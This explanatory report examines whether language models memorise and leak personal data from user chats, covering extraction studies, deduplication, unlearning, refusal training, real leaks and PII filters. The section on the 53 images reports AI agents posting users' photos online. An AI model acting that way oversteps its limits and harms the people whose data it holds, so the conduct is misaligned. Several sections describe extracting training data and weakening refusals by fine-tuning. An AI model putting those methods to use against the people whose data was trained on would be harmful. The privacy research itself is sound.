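Guessing may account for many other reported leaks. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that test prompts often contain clues to the answer. If the prompt contains the name Joan Petrie and the model completes her email address as joan.petrie@gmail.com, it may only have followed a common pattern for email addresses.

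To measure this, they calculate how much of the answer the prompt already contains. If $s$ is the true email address or phone number and $p$ is the prompt, the overlap is

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest piece of text found in both}}{\text{length of } s}$$

An overlap of 0 means the prompt contains none of the answer, and 1 means it contains all of it. The researchers tested three models in 32 languages, using a public collection of web pages that the models had been trained on. Given the 100 tokens before an email address, the largest model completed about 1% of the addresses correctly. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. The few phone numbers it completed correctly often came after a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers counted only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to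 nearly zero.

The models could also complete email addresses from pages outside the training set if the prompt contained enough information, which is strong evidence of guessing. About 80% of the addresses they produced from a name alone were at common public providers, mainly Gmail.

This correction is useful, but it doesn't show that models keep no personal data. An address that resembles its owner's name can be memorised too, and the test can't detect this. When the researchers asked for lists of phone numbers without giving any clue, about 0.3% of what the largest model wrote was real, a total of 2,074 numbers. They regard this as negligible. The models were fairly old, and the study covers only pretraining. Other researchers have recovered personal data from more recent released models.

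The canary experiments are better evidence about fine-tuning on chats because a model cannot guess the canaries. Joan Petrie's phone number is more like a canary than like an email address, since a model cannot work out the digits from her name.

### Rare details and when to stop training

A developer normally checks progress on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training, and stops when the model no longer improves on them. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, studied how well this protects personal details. They split a dataset in half and trained one model on each half. For any token $x_t$, they compared the two models' predictions:

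$$\text{advantage}_t = \log p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Both models learn what a phone number looks like, so that knowledge cancels out when they are compared. If Joan Petrie's letter were only in the target model's half of the data, that model would have an advantage in predicting her specific number.

In one of their tests, the model read the paperwork of an invented job applicant and had to extract the person's email, phone number and address. All three were visible in the input, as in the OpenAI experiment, and the loss covered only the answer. Memorisation stayed flat until the model reached its best performance on the validation set, and then rose. So having a secret visible in the input doesn't prevent the model from memorising it if training goes on long enough. The models were mostly small, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters,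 and may have been worse at copying than GPT-OSS-20B. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggested that a model that hasn't yet learned to copy might memorise even text that is in its input.

Stopping training at the best validation score removed much of the memorisation across all the tests, but it helped least with rare details. The researchers trained a model on 2,000 examples. As few as 1% of them required the model to give an applicant's favourite number, a random number that appeared nowhere in the text. The model memorised those few numbers much more strongly than when it trained on them alone. Training on the numbers alone stopped after one pass, when the validation score was best. With the mixed data, the ordinary examples kept improving the score for several more passes, and the model could memorise the numbers further on each pass.

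Much the same happens with a phone number in a long chat. Training continues because the model is learning something useful from the surrounding text, and the overall score does not show that it is also learning the number. In training on student essays containing real names and contact details, memorisation rose throughout, including before the best stopping point.

Memorisation was also stronger with smaller datasets and higher learning rates. A company that trains once on millions of chats therefore has a lower risk of memorisation than a hospital that makes many passes over a few thousand. Larger models did not consistently memorise more if training stopped at the best point.

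### Removing repeated text

Models memorise repeated text more strongly, so developers can reduce memorisation by deleting duplicates. Exact deduplication searches the whole dataset for identical stretches of text, typically of 50 tokens or more, and keeps one copy of each. Near-deduplication compares documents by the short phrases they share and drops those that overlap too much.

Removing duplicates from training data can greatly reduce how much of it a model reproduces. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. They then compared two models of the same size, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on a deduplicated version. In a million samples from each, the model trained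 on the deduplicated version reproduced about a twentieth as much of its training text as the other model did.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that deduplication reduced memorisation of text repeated up to about 100 times but not of text repeated more often, probably because the software missed some copies that differed slightly.

A serious weakness of filters for repeated text is that they can miss slightly different copies, which a model still memorises. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, planted sequences of 100 tokens in a set of books, fine-tuned a model on them and tested whether they could tell the planted sequences from new ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ten identical copies gave 0.90 and a single copy gave 0.59. Changing four tokens in each of the copies still gave 0.87, and if the changes were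 evenly spread, a filter that looks for 50 identical tokens in a row missed the copies. A later version of the work found that copies with 10% of their text changed kept 60% to 80% of the effect of exact ones, according to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026).

Chats are full of such near-copies. The nurse might ask for three versions of the letter, or start a new conversation with last week's draft. Each version would contain Joan Petrie's name and number with slightly different text around them. The line with her name and number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so an exact filter would not detect the repetition unless the surrounding text matched too. A developer could look for repeated identifiers instead. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) tests one such method, which drops training examples containing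 duplicate email addresses, and an alternative meant to reduce the repetition while keeping the examples.

Deduplication cannot catch a secret that appears only once, because there is no other copy to match it with. If someone's phone number appears in ten chats, even perfect deduplication leaves one copy, and the model is trained on it again with every further pass through the data. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how often a model reproduced training text. They also found that models very rarely reproduced passages with only one copy, so deduplication does reduce the overall risk. But *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) calls the method "not sufficient" for things like bank passwords and medical records, which it says should not be in the training data at all.

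### Unlearning, preference training and penalties

Developers can also try to limit memorisation during training or undo it afterwards. Szep and colleagues compared four ways of doing this on the hospital letters:

- Differential privacy adds noise during training and limits how much each example can change the model.
- Unlearning takes a trained model and trains it further to make chosen names less likely. Their method, UnDial, lowers the model's scores for those names and teaches it to match the result.
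- Regularisation applies the same pressure during fine-tuning, alternating with ordinary training.
- Preference training shows the model pairs of texts, one with names and one with the names masked, and teaches it to prefer the masked one. The method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

The table shows the results when the researchers supplied the first letter of each name. The task score measures how closely the follow-up plans resembled the real ones. Hits are correct names, with the number of different names in brackets. Most of the figures for the 1B model are averages over three to five runs, and the rest come from one run.

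| Method | Task score, 1B model | Hits, 1B model | Task score, 8B model | Hits, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.52 | 25 (15) | 0.40 | 83 (41) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 46 (14) | 0.74 | 48 (29) |
| Differential privacy | 0.70 | 27 (13) | 0.72 | 50 (29) |
| Unlearning | 0.70 | 29 (14) | 0.64 | 51 (22) |
| Preference training | 0.72 | 31 (13) | 0.70 | 3 (3) |
| Regularisation | 0.68 | 6,841 (142) | Not tested | Not tested |

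The best method for the small model cut the number of hits by about 40%, almost to the level of a model that had never seen the letters. The researchers are disappointed by this result, but a method that only prevents memorisation couldn't be expected to go much lower, because the remaining hits are mostly guesses.

Preference training cut the 8B model's hits from 48 to three, far below that level, so it must have suppressed guesses as well. It probably taught the model to avoid writing names, which is useful but different from removing them from the weights. An attacker might find a prompt that makes the model write them anyway. When asked to recover its training data, the small model produced about as many names after preference training as before, though most of them would have been guesses too.

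Regularisation backfired badly, and the model wrote names from the dataset far more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers blame conflicting training goals.

A more basic difficulty with unlearning is that the developer has to know what the model should forget. In this experiment, the researchers trained the model to forget one group of names and tested it on others, so the results show whether the effect spreads to other names, not how well the method removes a particular name. *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?* (2023) also warns that removing the data of the users most at risk could endanger the privacy of those who remain. If Joan Petrie asked a company to make its model forget her, the company might have to check that other patients' data had not become easier to extract.

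Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a method that needs no list of names. It uses their comparison between two models as a penalty during training. For each token, the loss becomes

$$-\log p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + w \cdot \max(0,\ \text{advantage}_t - c)$$

where $w$ is the strength of the penalty and $c$ is a threshold, normally zero. As long as the target model has no advantage over the reference, training proceeds as usual. Once it does, the penalty starts to cancel the ordinary training signal for that token. At $w = 1$ it cancels it completely, and above 1 it pushes the other way.

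In the test with 20 random favourite numbers among 2,000 examples, an unprotected model memorised the numbers almost perfectly. The penalty reduced memorisation nearly to the level of an untrained model, with hardly any loss of performance on the task. Differential privacy reduced it as much only by making the model's predictions several times worse, and most of a dozen simpler methods barely helped. The researchers ran similar comparisons on essays and medical cases, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the penalty generally gave the best balance between limiting memorisation and preserving performance.

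With the penalty, the target model learns from only half the data, and the researchers have not tested the penalty against an attacker who trains comparison models to get round it. The penalty also works only if a secret occurs in just one half. If the nurse's drafts ended up in both halves, each model would learn Joan Petrie's number, so neither would have an advantage and the penalty would not apply. A developer would need to put all of one user's chats in the same half, and even that would not help if a colleague whose chats were in the other half had pasted in a letter about the same patient.

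## Personal data recovered from released models, and leaks from deployed services

Researchers study what other people's finished models have retained by querying them and comparing the output with whatever copies of the training data they can get. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about 600 passages of training text from OpenAI's GPT-2, some of them containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others extracted more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries, and again found personal contact details. ChatGPT hardly ever reproduced training text in normal use, so its everyday output had been a poor guide to what it retained.

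Both teams recovered text from the web. Nasr's group checked ChatGPT's output against a large collection of web pages, so this check could not have identified a private conversation even if ChatGPT had reproduced one.

### Recovering post-training examples

Developers often use chats in post-training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reproduce data from that stage. They mainly used OLMo 2, an open model whose makers published its training data, including 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. They had the 13-billion-parameter version generate a million samples without giving it a topic, then searched the fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each.

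How much they recovered depended on what they counted as a match. A common measure counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

By convention, a character-matching score above 0.9 means the model has approximately memorised the text. Hardly any of the first batch of 100,000 samples scored that high. The researchers then compared texts using an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This comparison showed that the language model had reproduced far more, and the researchers conservatively estimate that character matching undercounts recoverable data by a factor of ten.

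One example is a multiple-choice arithmetic problem. The model reproduced the question, the correct answer and most of the explanation, but gave different wrong options. The copy scored 0.70 by character matching and 0.99 by the embedding model.

The details that changed in this example are the ones that matter for personal data. A phone number with three wrong digits exposes nobody, so the tenfold figure doesn't mean that models leak ten times as many phone numbers as people thought. But a loose retelling of the nurse's letter would still expose Joan Petrie if it kept the town, the sawmill and the epilepsy, and a character-matching test would miss it. A developer checking for leaks needs to match identifiers exactly and compare everything else by meaning.

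The model reproduced questions as well as answers, although masked fine-tuning would not train it to write the questions. It may have learned them earlier in training. Barbero and colleagues note that developers increasingly include question-and-answer data in earlier stages. A developer that included chats in those stages would lose much of the protection that masking gives. They also report that models reproduce examples used in reinforcement learning.

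The method requires control over the exact format of the model's input. Anyone who downloads an open model has that control, but companies that run closed models don't normally offer it, so the result doesn't directly apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

### Further training can make memorised data easier to recall

A model may have memorized an email address but rarely give it when asked. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested whether training a model on other data could make it give the address more often. They used emails from the energy company Enron, which a US regulator released during an investigation and which are now in the pretraining data of many models.

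The researchers chose 200 employees and discarded any address that followed a common pattern, such as firstname.surname. They also invented 100 employees with addresses that appear nowhere in the emails. Then they trained three models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to 1,052 obscure factual questions, none of which involved an email address.

In the table, recall is the share of the 200 addresses that a model gave correctly with ten attempts at each. The next two columns count the real addresses it listed when asked for any addresses, without being given a name.

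| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Listed before | Listed after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0 | 16 | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 | 0.135 | 5 | 65 | 13% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 | 0.370 | 50 | 83 | 9% | 9% |

Recall of the invented addresses stayed at zero, and the share of DeepSeek's listed addresses that were real rose only from 82.0% to 82.2%, so the models weren't just guessing more freely. Luo and colleagues' objection that prompts often give the answer away mostly doesn't apply to the listing test, because its prompt contained no names.

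Zhang and Mireshghallah describe the training questions as free of personal information, but their own example is a question about a named person's birthday. Rewarding a model for recalling obscure facts about people is fairly similar to rewarding it for recalling their email addresses, and training on mathematics might have had less effect. The figures come from the point in each run where recall was highest, so they show how far recall can rise rather than what a developer should expect. The Enron emails have also been public for two decades, whereas Joan Petrie's phone number might appear in one chat.

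Even so, a company that checks for memorised data after supervised fine-tuning and then runs reinforcement learning could release a model that discloses more than the one it tested.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, found a similar effect with data they had planted. They trained six small models on pairs of Enron names and addresses, then on unrelated text until the models gave the addresses less often. Fine-tuning the models on their own generated answers, without any genuine private records, raised recovery of 100 target addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points.

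Their best control used two matched versions of a model, only one of which had been trained on the target addresses. The same fine-tuning raised recovery from 42% to 63% in that version and produced no gain in the other. Recovering the extra addresses must therefore have depended on the earlier training. However, the addresses were not well hidden to begin with, since 42% could be recovered before the fine-tuning.

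The effect was much weaker when the researchers paired names with random values instead of real addresses. That is somewhat reassuring for Joan Petrie, because her phone number, like a random value, can't be guessed from her name. The effect also fell sharply after explicit unlearning.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training, which both OpenAI and Anthropic use, changes how a model responds when someone asks for Joan Petrie's number, but doesn't necessarily remove the number from the weights. In the experiments with Enron addresses, DeepSeek refused exactly as often after reinforcement learning as before, but gave more than twice as many correct addresses. Qwen3-8B still refused four requests in five, but its recall rose tenfold from a very low level. A developer that tracked only the refusal rate would have missed both increases.

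Neither study compared the same model with and without refusal training, so neither shows how much protection that training adds. Li and colleagues hid the addresses in their study by training the model on unrelated text, not by teaching it to refuse.

Refusals probably help most against casual curiosity. A neighbour who asks a hosted chatbot for the number and is refused will usually give up. Someone who has downloaded an open model can fine-tune it, and Zhang and Mireshghallah cite earlier work in which fine-tuning measurably weakened a model's safeguards even when the examples were harmless. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models.

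A model must also recognise when a request involves private information. Suppose another nurse asks for a sample referral letter for a patient with epilepsy. The nurse hasn't asked about a real person, so the model has no reason to refuse, but it could include details it had memorised in the letter.

According to OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence*, people can ask the company to remove verifiable personal data from its models' outputs. This presumably works by blocking answers too. OpenAI can keep such a block in place while it runs the model itself, but could not enforce one on a model whose weights it had released. Refusal training is worth having as a last layer of protection, but it doesn't justify leaving phone numbers in the training data.

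### Lee Luda

The clearest case of a chatbot passing private messages to strangers comes from South Korea. The start-up Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, where people submitted their conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging service. Science of Love charged a fee to estimate how much affection the messages showed. In December 2020 the company launched Lee Luda (also written Iruda), a chatbot that played a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

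Users soon reported that Luda was giving out names, addresses and bank account numbers. According to The Korea Times (2021), this revealed that Scatter Lab had built the chatbot from its dating app's data. It had earlier advertised its collection of 10 billion KakaoTalk conversations, but the people who submitted them did not know what the company was using them for.

South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users. Those users had handed over both sides of their conversations, so the company also held messages from their partners and exes. As with Joan Petrie, somebody else had given these people's words to a company.

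Luda selected each reply from about 100 million messages by women in their twenties, which Scatter Lab had stored. If a stored message contained a home address, Luda could send it word for word even if the model had memorised nothing. The leak therefore shows what happens when a company lets strangers query a database of unfiltered messages, but provides little evidence about what a language model's weights retain. A second version, released in October 2022, generated its own sentences instead, according to Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks*.

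The Asia Business Daily's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* reports that Scatter Lab said it had removed names, nicknames, email addresses, all digits and all English text. If so, its chatbot Luda could not have repeated a bank account number unless someone had written it out in Korean words. But the regulator found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses before training.

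In a smaller leak, Scatter Lab's own developers put AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, where they stayed from October 2019 to January 2021. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 place names, as well as people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. According to Cho's *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*, the company admitted that its automatic removal of real names had missed some.

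Accounts differ on how precise the place names were. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that they excluded districts and neighbourhoods, but Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* and a Korean legal article from Shin & Kim both say they included them. The Korean article is probably right. A first name, a neighbourhood and a love affair could be enough for an acquaintance to identify someone.

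On 28 April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (then about $92,900, or 15 US cents per app user) for eight violations. Scatter Lab had argued that users consented by logging in under terms that mentioned "new service development". The regulator replied that nobody could have foreseen a chatbot from those words. It also found that the company had collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, used information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of people who had closed their accounts.

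Before the ruling, Scatter Lab had promised to discard both the message database and the model. It still insisted that the model could not leak anything because it held only numerical values, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. Hamburg's regulator later made a more careful version of that argument about language models. Scatter Lab would delete the original conversations only for users who asked, which did little to protect the other people in those conversations.

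In June 2025 a Seoul court rejected Scatter Lab's claim that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently, and awarded plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The company appealed.

### Shared links, bugs and contractors

Most other known leaks of chats also had nothing to do with what a model had memorised. Chatbots typically let users share a conversation through a link, and if search engines can index the linked page, anyone can find it. More than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, became public this way, according to Mireshghallah and Li. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI withdrew a tick box that made shared ChatGPT conversations discoverable by search engines, after journalists found thousands of them on Google.

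These users had pressed a share button, though many probably thought only the friend they sent the link to would see the conversation. If the nurse shared a link to her tidied letter with a colleague, a search for Joan Petrie's name could turn up her diagnosis. The nurse's training setting wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't control who can open a link.

In March 2023 a caching error in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed names, email addresses and partial payment details for a small share of subscribers, according to PlainAI's *When AI leaks*, a brief educational page. The service had fetched the wrong stored record, though a user who saw someone else's chat title might think the model had absorbed other people's conversations.

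Reviewers can see personal details even when nothing malfunctions. In August 2025 Business Insider reported that contract workers rating conversations with Meta AI had seen users' names, phone numbers, email addresses and photographs. Meta said it had strict rules on who could see personal data. The workers' accounts aren't enough to estimate reliably how often this happens, but they are consistent with what the studies of real chats found.

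### The 53 images

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, had posted images uploaded by ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The company counted 53 cases. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that this could mean 53 images or 53 users with several images each, although other outlets report 53 images. The links were unlisted, but anyone who had one could presumably open it. OpenAI had most of the images taken down and was still working to remove the rest.

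Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, reports that the images came from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems. ICTjournal's *Des agents d’OpenAI publient en ligne des images d’utilisateurs* (2026) reports that they had been added to training and evaluation data. It is not publicly known which images were meant for training and which for testing, or whether any model had already trained on them.

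All of them came from accounts whose owners had not opted out of training. The Brussels Times writes that these users had "agreed" to let OpenAI use their data, but this overstates their consent, since the setting is on by default.

OpenAI had processed the data before the leak. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, the company removes account details and then runs a version of its Privacy Filter, which removes names, contact details and account numbers. That might remove personal details from a photographed letter, but it would not obviously do anything about a face, a living room or a child's school uniform. OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them, so it is impossible to judge how much harm they could do.

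The company also said it could not link the images to user accounts, so it presumably could not tell the affected users that their pictures had been online.

According to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the agents had access to the images because OpenAI trains on anonymised user data. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that such data might still contain personal information and might leak while models work with it. "Anonymised" seems too strong a word for these images, because nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check whether they show identifiable people.

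### Whether memorisation gets too much attention

These incidents support Mireshghallah and Li's position paper, whose title ends "Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!". They argue that researchers have focused too much on models reciting training data, while the more pressing harms come from how companies collect and keep chats and from what models can infer or look up about people. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. The tool could do this without any training on users' chats, and the name could help somebody break into an account, because websites often ask for a pet's name as a security question.

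Their list of incidents also includes more than 225,000 OpenAI logins for sale on criminal marketplaces and Samsung employees who pasted confidential material into ChatGPT. Neither incident depended on memorisation. Their survey of research papers is weaker support, because the 92% of papers they contrast with neglected topics include work on both memorisation and cryptographic protection for chats.

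Counts of known incidents also over-represent leaks that are easy to recognise. Journalists can find shared chats with a search engine. But if a chatbot gave a stranger someone's real phone number, the stranger would probably assume it was invented. Even the number's owner could not easily tell whether the chatbot got it from a chat or a web page, or produced it by chance.

There does not seem to be a well-documented public case of a frontier chatbot reproducing another user's chat from its weights. An early suspicion arose in January 2023, when an Amazon lawyer warned staff that ChatGPT's answers had closely matched internal material. But ChatGPT was then two months old, which left little time for a model to have trained on employees' chats, and the similar answers may simply have been correct answers to the same questions. A convincing case would need evidence that the text was too specific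 to guess, was not on the web, and had been in a chat used for training, and that no bug had fetched it from storage. Only the chatbot's developer could check most of this.

Hundreds of millions of people have used these chatbots for years, so if the chatbots often reproduced recognisable chats, somebody would probably have noticed. The lack of such reports is decent evidence against frequent leaks in normal use. It is much weaker evidence about whether chats can be extracted deliberately, because outside researchers have no private chats to compare a model's output with.

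For users of the large commercial chatbots, Mireshghallah and Li are probably right that stored transcripts are a bigger danger than memorisation at present. Memorisation matters more for an open model, because a company can take down a shared chat or fix a bug but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Mireshghallah's later work with Zhang also makes memorisation look somewhat more serious, since it found that a model can start to output memorised addresses that it did not output before. A hospital that published a small model fine-tuned on patient letters would have good reason to worry about memorisation first.

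The two dangers also share a cause, which is training on user data. The 53 images leaked from OpenAI's systems rather than from a model's weights, but according to Reuters the agents could reach them because the company trains on such data. If OpenAI had not kept those images for training and testing, its agents would have had no copies in its systems to post.

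## Detecting and removing personal details before training

A company that trains on chats can first search them for personal details and remove what it finds, as OpenAI does with a fine-tuned version of its Privacy Filter. Such tools have become much better since language models let them use context, but they still miss some names and numbers, and they remove harmless text that a model could have learned from.

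### From patterns to language models

The simplest tools search for fixed formats. A US Social Security number has three, two and four digits joined by hyphens, so a one-line rule can find it. Some rules also check whether the digits are valid. The nine digits of a US bank routing number, $d_1$ to $d_9$, have to satisfy

$$3(d_1+d_4+d_7) + 7(d_2+d_5+d_8) + (d_3+d_6+d_9) \equiv 0 \pmod{10}$$

The sum must end in zero. Only about one random nine-digit number in ten passes, so the check prevents most false alarms. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that uses this check when hiding personal details in prompts before the prompts leave the user's computer.

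Names have no fixed format, so finding them takes a name tagger, a small model trained to label the names of people, places and organisations. Presidio, a free toolkit from Microsoft, combines a tagger with pattern matching and lets companies add their own rules.

Taggers often mislabel words that have several meanings. In a police report, "Will" could be a witness or a verb, and "black" could describe a suspect or a car. Large language models are better at distinguishing these meanings, and a developer can give them instructions in plain English, such as to remove the name of any employer in a small town.

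Two numbers describe how well a tool works. Recall is the share of true identifiers that it finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are true identifiers. The F1 score combines them and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In Jathanna's tests, pattern matching alone reached an F1 of 65%. Adding a name tagger raised this to about 97%, and adding a model to check doubtful cases raised it by less than one point more. These figures are probably too high, because Jathanna tuned the program on the queries he used to test it.

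Language models are also slower. In a test on short résumés, *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 0.2 milliseconds for pattern matching and 38 milliseconds for Presidio, while a typical call to a large language model took about nine seconds. A developer with millions of chats might therefore run a small detector over all of them and send only the ones it flags to a larger model. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a 141-million-parameter detector built for this first pass.

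Once a tool has found a personal detail, the developer can mask it with a label, replace it with an invented detail, have a model rewrite the passage, or drop the whole chat.

### What would survive in the nurse's letter

The table shows what each method would probably do with the letter about Joan Petrie.

| Method | Probably removes | Probably leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | The phone number | Name, town, sawmill, epilepsy |
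| Patterns and a name tagger | Phone number and name, and the town if the tool is set to remove places | Sawmill, epilepsy |
| Privacy Filter | Phone number and name, perhaps the town | Sawmill, epilepsy |
| A language model told to remove anything that could identify her | Phone number, name, town, sawmill | Epilepsy |
| Dropping the chat | Everything | Nothing |

Even the phone number might remain, because the pattern that Yashwant and colleagues used matches ten-digit numbers and would miss a seven-digit local number like Joan Petrie's. Names are also harder to remove than the table suggests, because she might appear in the letter as "Joan Petrie" once and "Mrs Petrie" afterwards. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested a tool called GLiNER Guard, which sometimes masked a person's full name but missed the short form with a title.

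The second and third rows are close to what Microsoft says it removes before training. Removing the town matters most, because the sawmill job reveals much less without it. The language model leaves the epilepsy in because a referral letter without a diagnosis would be useless as a training example.

### How Privacy Filter works

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 as a free model that anyone can download. According to its model card, it began as a small generative language model (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI replaced the part that predicts the next token with a part that labels the existing tokens, and changed the model so that it could use the text on both sides of each token. The resulting model has 1.5 billion parameters, uses 50 million of them for any one token, and can run on a laptop.

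The tool looks for eight categories of information: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It labels each token as ordinary text or as the beginning, middle, end or whole of an identifier in one of these categories. There are 33 possible labels, four for each category and one for ordinary text. If each word were one token, the correct labels for "Joan Petrie telephoned" would be the beginning of a name, the end of a name and ordinary text.

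Picking the best label for each token separately could produce nonsense, such as the end of a name with no beginning. The tool therefore scores whole sequences of labels, in a step called span decoding. For a text of $T$ tokens with labels $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the score has the form

$$S(y) = a(y_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t(y_t) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} b(y_{t-1}, y_t) + e(y_T)$$

Here $s_t(y_t)$ is the model's score for giving token $t$ the label $y_t$, and $b$ is the score for moving from one label to the next. The terms $a$ and $e$ apply to the first and last labels. The tool forbids impossible moves and uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the highest-scoring sequence of labels without trying every one. The tool can then replace each identifier with the name of its category.

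Users can adjust $b$. If they make it easier to start or continue an identifier, the tool masks more text, which raises recall and lowers precision. They can't add a new category in the settings, so a company that wanted to remove diagnoses or employers would have to fine-tune the model on its own labelled examples.

### OpenAI's own tests

In its announcement, OpenAI reports an F1 of 96% on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six European languages, with 98% recall and 94% precision. OpenAI also published a corrected F1 of 97.4%, which excludes about 10,000 detections that the benchmark counted as mistakes but a language model classified as real identifiers. Human reviewers checked 100 of these and agreed with the model on all of them, so the correction seems fair. The correction hardly changed recall, which matters most for privacy.

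OpenAI's stress tests are more informative. The company generated about 3,600 short English examples in which a clue such as "my home landline number" appeared before the identifier, after it or not at all. The table shows recall.

| Type of identifier | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |
| Names | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Phone numbers | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
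| Dates | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Passwords and other secrets | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Addresses | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |

The tool depends heavily on clues for everything except names, email addresses, account numbers and web addresses. This could be a problem in chats, where people often reply to a question with only the answer. If a chatbot asks for a patient's phone number and a nurse types only the digits, the clue is in the chatbot's message. A developer that ran the tool on each message separately would lose that clue.

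Clues also help less when they are far from the detail they help identify. In one test, the user announces that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the distance grew. OpenAI suspects that the training data contained too few examples of this kind, but the model's design may also contribute. Each token can directly use only the 128 tokens on either side. If all eight layers of the model have this limit, a clue more than about 1,000 tokens away can't affect the label.

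When the clue came before the identifier, recall was 0.956 in English but between 0.715 and 0.821 in eleven other languages, with Turkish, Indonesian and Arabic lowest. The English figure seems inconsistent with the 0.863 in the table, since both seem to come from the same 1,181 examples. OpenAI may have averaged the results differently, so the gap between languages is more reliable than the exact values.

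Recall was also poor for unusual formats, at 0.674 for numbers written out as words and 0.631 for identifiers with odd spacing. Dictated messages might well contain numbers written out as words.

OpenAI says that Privacy Filter does not guarantee anonymisation. It recommends that users test the tool on their own data and keep human review for medical, legal and financial text. Human review would catch some of the details the filter misses, but another person would then read Joan Petrie's letter.

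### Scores for tokens, identifiers and whole documents

A tool can look much better or worse depending on what its testers count. Suppose an address has ten tokens and the tool masks nine of them. A token score gives it 90%. A span score, which counts whole identifiers, gives it zero if the boundaries have to match exactly. Under a document score, a text passes only if no part of an identifier is left in it, so this one fails.

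Privacy Filter's F1 on PII-Masking-300k is 96.0% for tokens and 92.6% for spans. The gap is far larger for passwords and keys in computer code, where F1 is 84.2% for tokens and 61.7% for spans.

Scoring rules also affect results on SPY, a synthetic benchmark of medical and legal questions that three groups have used to test Privacy Filter. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, required exact boundaries for each detected detail. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, also required the right category and used a smaller sample.

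| Test on SPY | What counted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, both subjects | Tokens | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| Uppala, medical | Exact spans | 0.324 | 0.818 | 0.464 |
| Uppala, legal | Exact spans | 0.314 | 0.814 | 0.453 |
| Zaratiana and colleagues, medical | Exact spans and categories | 0.271 | 0.671 | 0.386 |
| Zaratiana and colleagues, legal | Exact spans and categories | 0.250 | 0.640 | 0.360 |

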